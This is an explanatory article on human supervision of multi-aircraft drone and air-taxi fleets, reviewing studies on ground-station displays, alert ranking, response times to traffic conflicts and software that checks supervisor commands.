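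A map fills most of the screen. On the right is a column of small panels, called widgets, which the operator can collapse, remove or rearrange. One widget shows the vehicle's status, and two others cover the onboard automation systems ICAROUS and Safe2Ditch. ICAROUS steers around other aircraft and forbidden areas, and its widget shows whether it is active and whether it has detected a conflict. The map also shows the new flight path and marks safe and unsafe directions with coloured wedges. Safe2Ditch chooses a place for an emergency landing, and its widget lists the three best sites.

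In 2021 and 2022, six Langley operators each completed 17 simulated flights, and seven operators flew real drones. Each operator controlled only one drone at a time. They rated the station highly overall but gave low ratings to its messages, which were often unclear and did not explain how to fix a problem. The widgets for ICAROUS and Safe2Ditch were hardly tested because the drones could not send them the necessary data.

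Even with a single drone, some operators had trouble telling whether anything was wrong. Flights usually produced several needless error alerts, and a banner distracted operators with errors that weren't critical. One operator did not notice until after the flight that the station had lost its link to the drone. Another noticed the loss but was told it was normal.

Politowicz and colleagues warn that people who keep dismissing needless alerts may start to dismiss all alerts without reading them. They suggest letting the operator mute a particular error message for the rest of a flight, with a quick way to restore it. On a fleet display, the mute should apply to only one aircraft. Otherwise, a supervisor who muted alerts from a faulty sensor on one air taxi could miss a real warning from another.

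The researchers also tried MPATH with two aircraft in 2022, one real and one simulated. The operator was a member of the research team, so this was a practical trial, not an experiment. Like QGroundControl, that version kept one aircraft in focus at a time and had a control for switching to another, so it was closer to two single-aircraft displays than to a fleet display.

Pop-up alerts interfered with switching between aircraft, and the operator knew too little about the aircraft that was not in focus. The operator could also send a command to the wrong aircraft. Politowicz and colleagues recommend switching with one click, marking the active aircraft clearly, and requiring the operator to confirm the aircraft before sending any command.

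That last recommendation conflicts with two other points from the same source: emergency commands should be quick, and operators can learn to slide the confirmation bar by reflex as soon as it appears. A supervisor who confirms dozens of commands a day may well confirm one for the wrong air taxi. A prompt that names the aircraft, its destination and the effect of the command would be harder to misread, but it only helps if the supervisor reads it.

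In the trial, the operator also had to track how far colleagues had got with each aircraft's checklist, which a map can't show, so the researchers propose a shared checklist that updates live. Air taxis would need this even more, since the ground crew boards passengers and inspects the aircraft out of the supervisor's sight. Langley has since improved MPATH's multi-aircraft display, so the problems with switching apply to the early version.

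### From four aircraft to ten

In January 2026, Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology presented newer work from the MPATH project at a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). The paper, by Sun, Carmody and colleagues, is about designing a ground control station for several aircraft around the needs of its users. It appears in the AIAA conference volume *Human-Machine Teaming* (2026).

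According to Aerospace America, the team flew five drones at once to and from a simulated vertiport, but each supervisor monitored only one. The researchers then simulated supervising several aircraft and asked operators for their views, including on screen design. Operators who saw still pictures of a display for ten aircraft expected their attention to suffer and worried about the amount of information. Sun and colleagues concluded that "scaling from 4 to 10 vehicles would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

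Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, told Aerospace America that, according to the presentation, more than four aircraft would be problematic. She called this the first indication of a practical ratio. But the finding rests on operators' opinions of static pictures, so it is not a measured limit. It also concerns a jump from four aircraft to ten, so it provides little evidence about five or six.

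Still pictures could make supervising ten aircraft seem harder or easier than it is. They leave out movement and sound, which help people notice a change. They also leave out the interruptions and requests arriving close together that make a real shift difficult. The conclusion about the interface is better supported, because a display that looks crowded in a picture is unlikely to become clearer in use. Michael Politowicz, a co-author, told the magazine that the number of aircraft depends on what operators have to do.

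### A hundred drones on one display

Aviation experts reacted very differently to a display for a much larger fleet in a study by NASA's Ames Research Center. *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* (Scheff, 2021) reports interviews with experts whose jobs resembled the future supervisor's. They used a working display in two simulations of drone food deliveries over downtown San Diego. The display had a map in the centre. The left side showed a table of drones and their tasks, a list of recently viewed drones and a list of alerts. The right side showed a table of readings such as altitude and battery level, a chat window and checklists.

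In the first simulation, the experts supervised 12 drones and had to react when part of the airspace was reserved for another use. They followed each drone's position and progress on the map. In the second, they supervised 100 drones, two of which developed faults. They reported relying more on the side panels and looking less at drones that were flying normally. Given high levels of automation, they felt able to manage the problems in both simulations without help and without handing drones to a colleague.

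A likely reason for the shift is that a hundred moving symbols are hard to tell apart, whereas a table has a separate line for each drone. However, the type of problem also changed with the number of drones. Closed airspace is easiest to understand on a map, while a fault in one drone is easiest to find in a table of readings, so the experts might also have turned to the tables if two of 12 drones had been faulty.

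The Ames experts were confident with 100 drones, while Langley's operators were worried about ten. These are opinions about different jobs. The Langley operators expected to monitor every aircraft, which they thought impossible with several. The Ames experts had largely stopped doing so and waited for exceptions. Their confidence shows that waiting for exceptions felt manageable with two faults, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a third fault that the software had missed.

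### Showing only the exceptions

A designer can build this way of working into the display by dimming or hiding normal aircraft so that exceptions stand out. The supervisor can then easily find an aircraft that needs a decision, and their work depends mainly on the number of exceptions, more than on the size of the fleet.

A display that hides normal aircraft also hides any fault the automation fails to flag. If an air taxi's battery sensor is stuck at a healthy value, for example, nothing in the reading would trigger an alert. On a display that shows every aircraft, a supervisor might notice that this battery's reading has not dropped for five minutes while the others have. With normal aircraft hidden, the supervisor would see the same empty screen as if the whole fleet were healthy.

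Making the software more sensitive catches more faults but also produces more false alerts, and their number grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose each aircraft has one real problem per 100 flight hours and one false alert per ten. Ten out of every eleven alerts are false. With three aircraft in the air, the supervisor gets an alert about every three hours. With thirty, the supervisor gets one about every 18 minutes and, after dismissing nine in a row, may dismiss the next too quickly.

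A compromise is to show normal aircraft in less space instead of hiding them. Each could keep a narrow strip with its battery forecast, its deviation from the plan and the age of its latest data. The age matters because a symbol that has stopped updating can look like an aircraft in steady flight. MPATH's operators asked to see the age of data on surrounding traffic. There is little reason to hide any of the three air taxis in Boeing's plan, since three strips take up hardly any space. The choice becomes difficult only with much larger fleets, where showing every aircraft clutters the display again.

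### FleetScape and its miniature city

The six pilots who tested FleetScape with 5, 10 and 15 inspection drones also shifted towards handling exceptions as the fleet grew. Through mixed reality headsets, they saw in front of them a three-dimensional model of five buildings, which Xu and colleagues call a sandtable. The selected drone appeared in detail and the others as simple markers. Most pilots put a flat map on the left, a text board with each drone's status on the right, and the camera view above the sandtable. Sounds announced warnings and landings.

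The pilots' scores for the state of individual drones fell sharply between five drones and ten, as described earlier. Their knowledge of the mission held up better, from 0.76 with five drones to 0.70 with fifteen on a scale from 0 to 1. But that average combines questions whose scores moved in opposite directions:

| Question during a pause | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which buildings have drones working on them? | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
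| How many buildings have finished surfaces? | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| How many drones have stopped? | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Why have they stopped? | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement in the first row to the live scans of the buildings on the sandtable. A simpler explanation is that fifteen drones spread over five buildings will usually leave few buildings without one, so a pilot could score well by naming them all. The other rows suggest that pilots saw where the activity was but understood less of it. With only six pilots, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

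Pilots used the sandtable most, but turned to the text board to deal with alerts. They had difficulty selecting a moving drone on the sandtable when others were close by, so they had to find it on the board. The Ames experts' greater use of side panels is consistent with this. Although a spatial display is good for seeing where aircraft are, a list is often better for finding one among many.

The study cannot show that a sandtable is better than ordinary screens, because the pilots never flew the same mission with both. Xu and colleagues also did not vary how complicated the city was. Jia, Shridhar Alva and colleagues address the effects of interface design and environmental complexity, along with differences between humans and AI, in *Understanding Situation Awareness in Multi-UAV Supervision*. Designers need to know how interface design and complexity interact, since a map that is clear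 with three air taxis on simple routes may be unreadable when routes cross between tall buildings.

Two pilots suggested grouping drones, such as by the building they were inspecting, so that they could monitor and command each group as a whole. For air taxis, the natural group would be all the aircraft bound for one vertiport. If the vertiport closed while three aircraft were heading there, the display could show one problem that lists all three instead of three separate alerts. The supervisor would still need to see each aircraft's battery level, because they might not all have enough charge to reach the same alternative landing site.

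### Three alerts in ten seconds

Alerts usually differ in cause and deadline. Suppose three air taxis raise alerts within ten seconds while their supervisor is talking to a controller. Company rules require the supervisor to approve diversions, and each problem takes 40 seconds to deal with. All times are measured from the first alert.

| Aircraft | Alert | Arrives at | Decision needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
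| A | Cabin camera has failed | 0 s | End of flight |
| B | Battery will fall below its reserve | 4 s | 60 s |
| C | Landing pad is blocked | 9 s | 240 s |

After 60 seconds, aircraft B will have passed the last point from which it can reach another vertiport with its reserve intact.

A flat list shows the alerts in order of arrival, all in the same style. If the supervisor finishes the radio call at 10 seconds and starts with the oldest alert, the camera alert from aircraft A takes until 50 seconds and the decision on aircraft B comes at 90 seconds, 30 seconds too late. Starting with the newest alert doesn't help, because B is still second. If the supervisor reads all three alerts first, at five seconds each, they choose B at 25 seconds and finish at 65, still five seconds late.

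A ranked display puts B at the top, with its remaining time and the nearest suitable vertiport. The supervisor does the same work at the same speed but in a different order, starting on B at 10 seconds and finishing at 50, with ten seconds to spare. C is finished at 90 seconds, well before its deadline, and the camera on A can wait.

The ranking can be wrong if the software's estimates are wrong. If the software uses an old wind report and estimates that B has four minutes left when it has one, C may move to the top, and a supervisor who follows the display will miss B's deadline. Severity labels alone would not solve this, because B and C might both count as serious. The display should show the deadline and the reason for each rank, so that a supervisor who knows the wind has changed can overrule the ranking.

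The ranked list can also hide a connection between two problems. If it proposes the same vertiport for aircraft B and C, and that vertiport has only one free pad, a supervisor who accepts both proposals will create a new emergency. The supervisor could see the conflict on the shared map or in the pad reservations, but the software should check for it before making the second proposal.

### Assistants and explanations

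An assistant that ranks problems and suggests solutions has not yet brought a clear improvement in tests. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. Each pilot completed two trials with the assistant and two without it, each lasting about 15 minutes. In each trial, either one drone's battery drained too fast or worsening weather affected all four drones.

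In every trial, pilots had a map, a timeline and a small library of "plays", ready-made sets of actions for sending drones back to base, landing them at once or giving one drone's remaining route to another. The assistant added a mission risk score from 0 to 100, coloured green, yellow or red, with a small graph of the last four minutes. Once the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected the drones it applied to. Pilots could type "why" to get the reason.

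Pilots seemed to prefer the version with the assistant, but Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant difference in performance. Workload averaged 20.9 with the assistant and 22.4 without it, and self-rated situation awareness was 27.3 and 27.4 out of 46, respectively. Trust was slightly higher with the assistant, but not significantly.

The trials gave the assistant little chance to help, since workload was already low and each trial had only one underlying problem. With only ten pilots, the test also could not rule out a modest benefit. Still, the pilots' liking for the assistant was not evidence that they could handle more aircraft, which matters to a company that wants to justify a larger fleet by adding an assistant. A fairer test would present several problems with different deadlines, as in the case of the three air taxis.

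Supervisors also need to know why an aircraft has acted on its own, but explanations take time to read. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied this with a display for search drones in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). When a drone detected mist, for example, a box showed the cause, the drone's decision to fly lower and slower, and the exact changes in speed and altitude.

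Twenty-six university students taking a course on drone software watched recordings of such missions. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The students were familiar with drones but not trained as supervisors, and they did not have to give commands. A working supervisor would have more experience but also less time to read.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang shortened the explanations by pairing each event with the action it caused. They moved the relevant video frames into the box so people could check the explanation without searching the screen. If a drone needed manual control, an icon and text blinked. The full box appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low; otherwise, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting by itself.

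The confidence rule reduces reading but has the same hazard as showing only exceptions. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If a drone makes such a mistake with high confidence, its supervisor gets only the short explanation of the decision that most needs checking. For air taxis, choosing the level of detail by consequence as well as confidence would be safer. A diversion with passengers on board deserves an explanation even when the software's confidence is high, while a small speed change does not. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang similarly recommend prioritising explanations of behaviour that could endanger the mission.

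### Catching up after an interruption

A supervisor who has spent 40 seconds on one aircraft needs to find out what the others did in that time. Some tools replay the missed period, and others list the main events. A replay shows how the situation developed, but the fleet keeps moving while the supervisor watches, so a 40-second replay at four times normal speed takes about 13 seconds to catch up. A list is usually faster to read, but the supervisor has to work out how the events are related.

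*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) describes a test of an event timeline at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each participant played a military commander whose team of drone operators was protecting a convoy. The timeline marked events such as an attack on the convoy or the loss of a drone, and the commander could select an event to see more about it on the main displays.

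With the timeline, people took longer to recover from interruptions but made more accurate decisions, especially in complex situations. People without military experience tended to benefit more than those with it. The slower recovery agrees with Hodgetts and colleagues' later results from naval simulations. The delay may be acceptable if it leads to a better decision about an air taxi that can hold for several minutes, but not if the aircraft has only a minute left to divert. The supervisor should therefore see urgent alerts first and open the timeline only if there is time.

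An event list would show that an aircraft had changed its destination while the supervisor was looking elsewhere, which people easily miss because of change blindness. It would not show a slow rise in energy use that never crossed the threshold for an event, or remind the supervisor of a plan to check that aircraft at its next waypoint. Wan and colleagues cite a workplace study in which supervisors failed to return to their earlier activity after almost half of interruptions. A simple remedy would be to let the supervisor pin a reminder to an aircraft before turning to another.

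## How quickly a supervisor can intervene in an emergency

Even when a display immediately shows which aircraft needs help, the supervisor still has to act and the aircraft has to respond. An air taxi whose destination has closed can keep flying for several minutes while its supervisor picks another vertiport, but two aircraft on a collision course may have only seconds. Whether a supervisor can help depends on how long the whole intervention takes, and most experiments measure only part of that time.

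### From the alert to the aircraft's response

Suppose a helicopter takes off from a hospital roof and climbs towards the route of an air taxi. If the supervisor is to keep the two apart, the intervention has six parts:

1. Noticing. An alert sounds, and the supervisor turns away from another aircraft to see which one it concerns.
2. Understanding. The supervisor works out where the helicopter is heading and whether the air taxi is already avoiding it.
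3. Deciding. The supervisor chooses whether to turn, climb, slow down or leave the automation alone.
4. Entering the command. The supervisor selects the air taxi, sets a new heading and sends it.
5. Datalink delay. The command takes time to reach the aircraft, and the traffic picture behind it was already slightly old when the supervisor saw it.
6. The aircraft's response. The air taxi rolls into a turn and has to move far enough sideways to miss the helicopter.

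A supervisor notices a problem within seconds when there is an alarm, but it can take minutes otherwise, as it did for the Wing pilots who missed a change in the weather report that set off no alarm. Understanding the problem is hardest for a supervisor who has not been actively involved in the flight. At a 2018 National Academies workshop on uncrewed aircraft, Mica Endsley said decades of research had shown that the more reliable automation is, the less able people are to take over from it. Supervisors may therefore be slower to help an air taxi that almost never needs it.

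"Response time" can refer to any of three measurements. Reaction time ends with the person's first action, such as a click on the alert. The time to a first command ends when the person sends an instruction to the vehicle. The time to a good decision ends when the person sends an instruction that solves the problem, which is much harder to measure because somebody has to judge which instructions would work. Researchers often report only the reaction time or the time to a first command, and they don't agree on the names. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on automated cars and found that different teams use "takeover time" and "takeover reaction time" for the same measurement.

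### Fifteen seconds over a city

The top cruising speed in Boeing's plan is 120 knots (138 mph, or about 62 metres a second). At that speed, an air taxi covers about 925 metres in 15 seconds, and two air taxis flying directly towards each other close a gap of about 1,850 metres.

Fifteen seconds is a realistic time for a supervisor to send a first command after a traffic alert. Pilots with three or five uncrewed aircraft took that long on average in a NASA simulation described in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues.

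The aircraft then needs time to get out of the way. In a turn with 20 degrees of bank, it accelerates sideways at about 3.6 metres per second squared (gravity multiplied by the tangent of 20 degrees). The time it needs to move 150 metres to one side is therefore:

t = √(2 × 150 / 3.6) ≈ 9 seconds

Adding one second for the datalink brings the total to 25 seconds. If only one of the two air taxis turns, they must be more than three kilometres apart when the alert sounds. The bank angle, the 150 metres and the link delay are illustrative, but no plausible values would reduce the distance to a few hundred metres. A helicopter that appears from behind a building may be less than one kilometre away when the air taxi's sensors first detect it.

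Some emergencies are over before a supervisor can affect them, while others leave time to think. The table sorts five examples for an air taxi flying at 120 knots.

| Emergency | Time available | What a supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft one kilometre ahead, head-on | 8 s | Nothing in time |
| Loss of all lift at 1,200 feet | 9 s | Nothing in time |
| Obstacle on the pad 30 seconds before landing | 30 s | Choose another pad after the aircraft has broken off its approach |
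| Vertiport closes while the aircraft is ten nautical miles away | 5 min | Choose another vertiport |
| Passenger falls ill in cruise | Minutes | Send the aircraft to a vertiport near a hospital |

The aircraft must handle an imminent collision or a loss of lift by itself, because even a supervisor who made no mistakes would respond too late. Boeing's plan is consistent with this, since its aircraft avoids collisions automatically.

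The blocked pad is a borderline case in which the aircraft and the supervisor can share the work. If the aircraft breaks off the approach without waiting for approval, its supervisor has time to find it another pad. But hovering drains the battery quickly, and even circling uses some of the reserve.

When a supervisor has minutes to act, making a good decision matters more than making a quick one. Suppose a passenger has a heart attack while the air taxi is flying directly away from the best hospital. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds longer to turn the aircraft around, it arrives a minute later, because it flies away for another 30 seconds and needs another 30 seconds to get back. But if the supervisor uses that time to check that an ambulance can meet the aircraft, this may save more than a minute.

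Getting permission from air traffic control can take longer than the supervisor's own decision. In the recordings that Saephan and Sadler analysed, a pilot with four air taxis spent an average of 17 seconds on each request to enter a controlled area, from first word to final acknowledgement. The aircraft flies another kilometre in that time. That delay is acceptable when a vertiport closes, but not when a helicopter is climbing into the route.

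### Traffic conflicts with one, three and five aircraft

The best measurements of how quickly one person can intervene for several aircraft come from a simulation whose first results NASA presented in September 2018. The simulation tested whether detect and avoid, as designed for a pilot with one aircraft, would still work for a pilot with several.

Fifteen active-duty drone pilots with mostly military experience each completed three 40-minute trials, with one, three and five aircraft. The order varied between pilots, so practice did not favour any fleet size. The simulated aircraft resembled the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, and flew over northern California at 5,000 to 12,000 feet. Rorie and colleagues report that the aircraft cruised at 110 to 140 knots, close to the speed of an air taxi.

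The pilots sent the aircraft to circle over chosen places for four or five minutes at a time. They set up each route and circling pattern themselves and timed the circling with an on-screen stopwatch. In each trial, they also had to search a camera picture twice, and the researchers steered other aircraft into conflict with theirs six times.

Monk and colleagues measured whether the pilots kept their aircraft "well clear" of this traffic. By the standard they used, an aircraft is no longer well clear if another is on course to pass within about 0.66 nautical miles horizontally and 450 feet vertically in roughly 35 seconds or less. A yellow alert appeared at most 55 seconds before that point, which left the pilot time to talk to a controller before manoeuvring. A red alert appeared 25 seconds or less before it and meant the pilot had to manoeuvre immediately.

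| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First command after a yellow alert | 15.7 s | 19.9 s | 19.2 s |
| First command after a red alert | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Conflicts in which the pilot failed to stay well clear | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time before the pilot sent the aircraft back to its route | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Total score on the NASA workload questionnaire | 32 | 66 | 76 |

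The pilots resolved 99% of the conflicts, and Monk and colleagues concluded that the system coped remarkably well with several aircraft. In an earlier NASA study, pilots with one aircraft took 18 seconds to respond to yellow alerts and 10 seconds to respond to red ones. Response times with five aircraft were nearly the same.

Much of the extra time came from switching between aircraft. The map showed traffic alerts for only one aircraft at a time. If that aircraft was in conflict, pilots sent a command after 12 to 13 seconds, regardless of fleet size. If a different aircraft was in conflict, pilots heard the alert and saw a banner, but had to select that aircraft before steering it. In those cases they sent a command after 14.3 seconds with three aircraft and 15.5 with five, though the difference from the times for the aircraft already on the map was not statistically significant.

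Rorie and colleagues also report an initial response time, presumably up to the pilot's first action at the controls. It was about 5 seconds for pilots with one aircraft, and 9.3 seconds for pilots with five when the conflict involved an aircraft that was not on the map. In every case, pilots took another six to eight seconds to give their first command. Having more aircraft therefore seems to have delayed the start of the response without slowing the choice of a manoeuvre. This favours displays that quickly bring up the aircraft in trouble, which the pilots asked for. Automatic switching can be dangerous, however, if the display changes while the supervisor is entering a command for a different aircraft.

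The longest delays occurred when two aircraft received yellow alerts at the same time. Pilots usually dealt first with the one on the map, after about 17 seconds. The other received its command after 28 to 30 seconds, and some pilots did not realise it was in danger until its alert turned red.

Response times also varied between pilots. The average had a standard error of 2.3 seconds, which for 15 pilots implies a standard deviation of about 9 seconds. Roughly one pilot in six would then take 39 seconds or more. An air taxi flying at 120 knots would travel at least 2.4 kilometres before one of those pilots sent the command.

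### Why the low failure rate does not settle the matter

With two failures in 89 conflicts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%, so the experiment cannot show that supervising five aircraft is as safe as supervising one. NASA also excluded a sixteenth pilot, whose response times and failure rate were extremely poor. A safety case has to cover slow pilots too, even though excluding an outlier represents the typical pilot better.

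Only one of the three failures happened because the pilot responded too late. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic in time but then turned back towards the route too soon. A study that recorded only the time to the first command would have counted both as successes.

As the number of aircraft rose, the pilots' other work slowed far more than their response to alerts. With one aircraft, they let it circle an average of 16 seconds longer than necessary. The average rose to 76 seconds with three aircraft and 214 with five. They also left aircraft off their routes for longer after a conflict, because they were busy with other tasks and no sound signalled that the danger had passed. Among ten of the pilots, the time taken to answer text questions about their aircraft rose from 44 seconds to 81.

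Alarms kept pilots' responses fairly quick even when they had too much to do, while tasks without an alarm were delayed. This is a strong reason for an air taxi company to have an alarm for every event that the software can recognise but a person must handle.

The pilots thought they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most, and one called five "definitely the workload max". But they had to do a lot of the navigation manually, whereas an air taxi navigates itself. The researchers also deliberately kept the pilots busy to find out where performance would break down, so an air taxi supervisor may have more time to spare.

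Supervisors would have less time to respond in urban traffic than pilots had in the simulation. By the experiment's well-clear standard, two air taxis approaching head-on at 120 knots would be too close while still more than four kilometres apart. The yellow alert would have to come when they were about 11 kilometres apart, a fifth of the length of the shortest flight in Boeing's plan. Frequent air taxi services over one city could hardly keep aircraft that far apart, so their alerts would have to come later. People respond faster when they have less time, as the quicker responses to red alerts suggest, but the pilots who achieved the 99% success rate had the longer warning.

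### Drivers who take over from automated cars

Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars than in aircraft. In the usual experiment, they let a simulated car drive itself and then ask the driver to take over before it reaches an obstacle. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically defined as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10%.

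In a 2019 analysis of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over, with study averages ranging from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. Another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, found an average of only 1.1 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers needed 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic, even though they had nothing else to do.

Averages are a poor guide to how much time a driver needs, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues therefore define the time that a car should allow as a sum:

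time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a driver has after the first input to do everything else, such as steadying the car and getting around the obstacle. In the studies compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so the driver's first input came less than a third of the way through the recommended time.

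If an air taxi supervisor's first command took 12 seconds and the same proportion held, the time budget would be about 39 seconds. There is no particular reason to expect exactly that proportion in the air, but the estimate is a useful warning against planning operations around the first command alone.

The car figures do not transfer to air taxis. A driver sits in the vehicle, sees the road through the windscreen and has only one vehicle to understand. Turning a wheel by two degrees also takes less time than finding the right aircraft and sending it a heading over a radio link. These differences probably explain why drivers averaged under three seconds, while NASA's pilots needed 12 seconds even with a single aircraft.

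### Remote support for automated cars

Remote driving centres are a closer comparison because the person is also at a desk. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated automated cars through road works. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, so participants decided only which way to go.

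Participants left more requests unresolved as the number of cars rose, and each car spent longer waiting. Their average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a scale up to 20. The way they gave instructions affected workload almost as much, with an average of 9.7 when they drew the path with a mouse and 6.1 when they chose from paths that the software suggested.

An air taxi could save its supervisor time in the same way by offering two or three suitable vertiports instead of asking for a route. The supervisor would still need to know why the aircraft had left out the others. Colley and colleagues did not simulate link delay, and their participants, who averaged 24 years old, had no experience of remote control. They also reported no takeover times, so their study is better evidence on the design of commands than on how quickly a trained supervisor can respond.

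In an emergency, the main difference between cars and air taxis is that a car can usually stop. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) assume that an automated car can always stop safely and then wait for an operator, who handles one vehicle at a time. Colley and colleagues cite a warning by Cummings and others that expecting a remote operator to take over a fast car within seconds would be unsafe. That leaves remote takeover for cars that have already pulled over or are moving at less than 10 mph.

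An air taxi cannot pull over and wait for help as a car can. It has to reach somewhere to land, and it uses up its energy reserve on the way. Evidence that a remote operator can rescue a stationary car in two minutes therefore does not show that a supervisor could rescue an aircraft as quickly.

### No measurements for air taxis over a city

None of these studies measured how quickly an air taxi supervisor takes over in dense urban traffic, and there may be no published measurement. Monk and colleagues timed responses to traffic alerts, but for large military-type drones outside cities. Saephan and Sadler simulated air taxis on a city route, but they timed radio calls rather than emergency responses.

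Research on uncrewed aircraft in general is also thin. Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed how control passes between automation and pilots in *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*. They examined 188 publications and kept 52, which also covered crewed flight, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control. The review lists better displays, training, automation design and organisation as possible remedies, but concludes that researchers need to better understand their benefits for drone operations. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues identified requirements for supporting pilots who intervene in automated drone flight.

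Any claim that a supervisor can take over an air taxi within a certain number of seconds is therefore based on data from other vehicles or on assumptions. The 15-second estimate is accurate enough to conclude that a supervisor can't be relied on to prevent an imminent collision, because the real figure would have to be several times smaller to change that conclusion. But it is too imprecise to set the latest moment at which an aircraft should ask for help with a diversion.

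### When an intervention makes things worse

A supervisor can turn a manageable problem into a dangerous one by acting too fast. Liang and colleagues report that drivers who have little time to take over do so sooner but perform worse, partly because they overreact. An air taxi supervisor who sees a helicopter on the left and immediately sends the aircraft to the right may not have checked for traffic there. The automation may also have been about to make a gentler correction.

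The supervisor may also choose the right manoeuvre but send it to the wrong aircraft. Pilots in the San Francisco simulation often used the wrong call sign, even with only four air taxis. Suppose a supervisor wants one aircraft to descend below the helicopter but has selected another, which is flying over tall buildings. The command sends the second aircraft down towards the buildings and leaves the first in danger. The supervisor may notice only when the first fails to descend, and must then correct both.

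A command can also arrive after the situation has changed. If the air taxi starts to avoid the helicopter by itself while the supervisor is typing, a heading that made sense five seconds earlier may turn it back toward the helicopter. At a 2018 workshop summarised by Rorie and colleagues, specialists asked whether automatic collision avoidance should lock out the remote pilot, and how the pilot would know that it had.

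One reason to lock out supervisor commands during an automatic avoidance manoeuvre is that a person who needs 12 seconds to give a command can hardly improve on a manoeuvre that lasts ten. But sensors make mistakes, and an aircraft that swerves to avoid a false radar echo might approach a real obstacle with nobody able to stop it. A short lock still seems the better choice for air taxis, because a supervisor is unlikely to recognise a false echo and send a correction within a few seconds. The lock should end as soon as the immediate danger has passed, when the supervisor has time to help again.

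### Checking commands before the aircraft carries them out

Software can prevent some harmful interventions by treating the supervisor's command as a request. Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, developed this idea for a person who directs a small drone by voice, gesture or buttons on a screen. The software first works out which manoeuvre the person wants and rejects the request if it is not confident enough. It then predicts the drone's path and checks four things:

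- The path stays far enough from the ground and from obstacles.
- It keeps a minimum distance from the predicted paths of other drones.
- The movement stays within limits on distance, speed and rate of turn.
- The information is reliable, including the drone's position and the age of the data on its neighbours.

If a request to move right would bring the drone too close to a hillside, the software shortens the movement until the path is safe, or rejects the request if no shorter movement is safe. It keeps checking during the manoeuvre, and the drone stops and hovers if it is about to break a limit. Each request moves the drone by no more than about a metre, which limits the effect of a mistake.

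Nelson and colleagues have built only an early prototype, which they tested in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. It halted or limited the drone's movements when they placed obstacles in the way. The model does not yet account for wind, satellite positioning errors or communication delays, all of which an air taxi would encounter on ordinary flights.

The principle is still useful for air taxis, although the limits would have to be very different. Before accepting a diversion, the software could check that the battery will last, the landing pad is free and the route is clear. These checks would take a fraction of a second and are more dependable than a confirmation prompt, which a busy supervisor may accept without reading.

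Shortening a command makes less sense for a diversion than for a small sideways movement, because flying halfway to another vertiport is not a safer version of flying there. The software would have to accept the diversion, reject it or propose a different vertiport. After a rejection, the supervisor has to decide again, and if the rejection message doesn't include a reason, the check could take more time than it saves.

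These checks catch commands that are dangerous for the aircraft that receives them. If the supervisor sends a harmless change of altitude to the wrong air taxi, the command passes all four. To catch this mistake, the software would have to check which aircraft has the problem. For example, it could prompt the supervisor to confirm an avoidance command sent to an aircraft without a traffic alert.

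A harder problem arises when the supervisor intervenes because the software is wrong. Suppose an air taxi's battery sensor shows a healthy charge, but the supervisor notices that the reading is stuck and orders an early landing. If the software then rejects the landing as unnecessary, or rejects it based on a faulty map of the landing site, it blocks the person who found the fault. A check should therefore use different sensors or data from the automation it protects wherever possible. Where that is impossible, the supervisor needs a way to override the check, even though this allows some of the errors it was meant to stop.

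### After the supervisor hands control back

An intervention may solve the immediate problem but leave the automation less able to carry on. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in drone navigation software that learns by trial and error and keeps a memory of recent observations, which helps it allow for traffic its sensors can no longer detect.

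During an override, the software keeps updating this memory while someone else chooses the movements. When the software regains control, its memory fits the flight less well than it would have without the interruption. It may then choose a poor course, which leads to unfamiliar observations and more poor choices.

The researchers simulated flights in pairs with the same starting position and traffic. The software steered throughout one flight, while in the other a substitute for a supervisor took over for one or two seconds. They excluded collisions during the override and in the first second and a half afterwards, so as not to attribute collisions caused by a poor return of control to the navigation software.

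Even a sensible override, in which the substitute simply steered away from the nearest aircraft, caused the drone to fail to complete about 18% of flights in which it would otherwise have succeeded. A single two-second override led to such failures in 48% of pairs, compared with about 30% for four half-second overrides.

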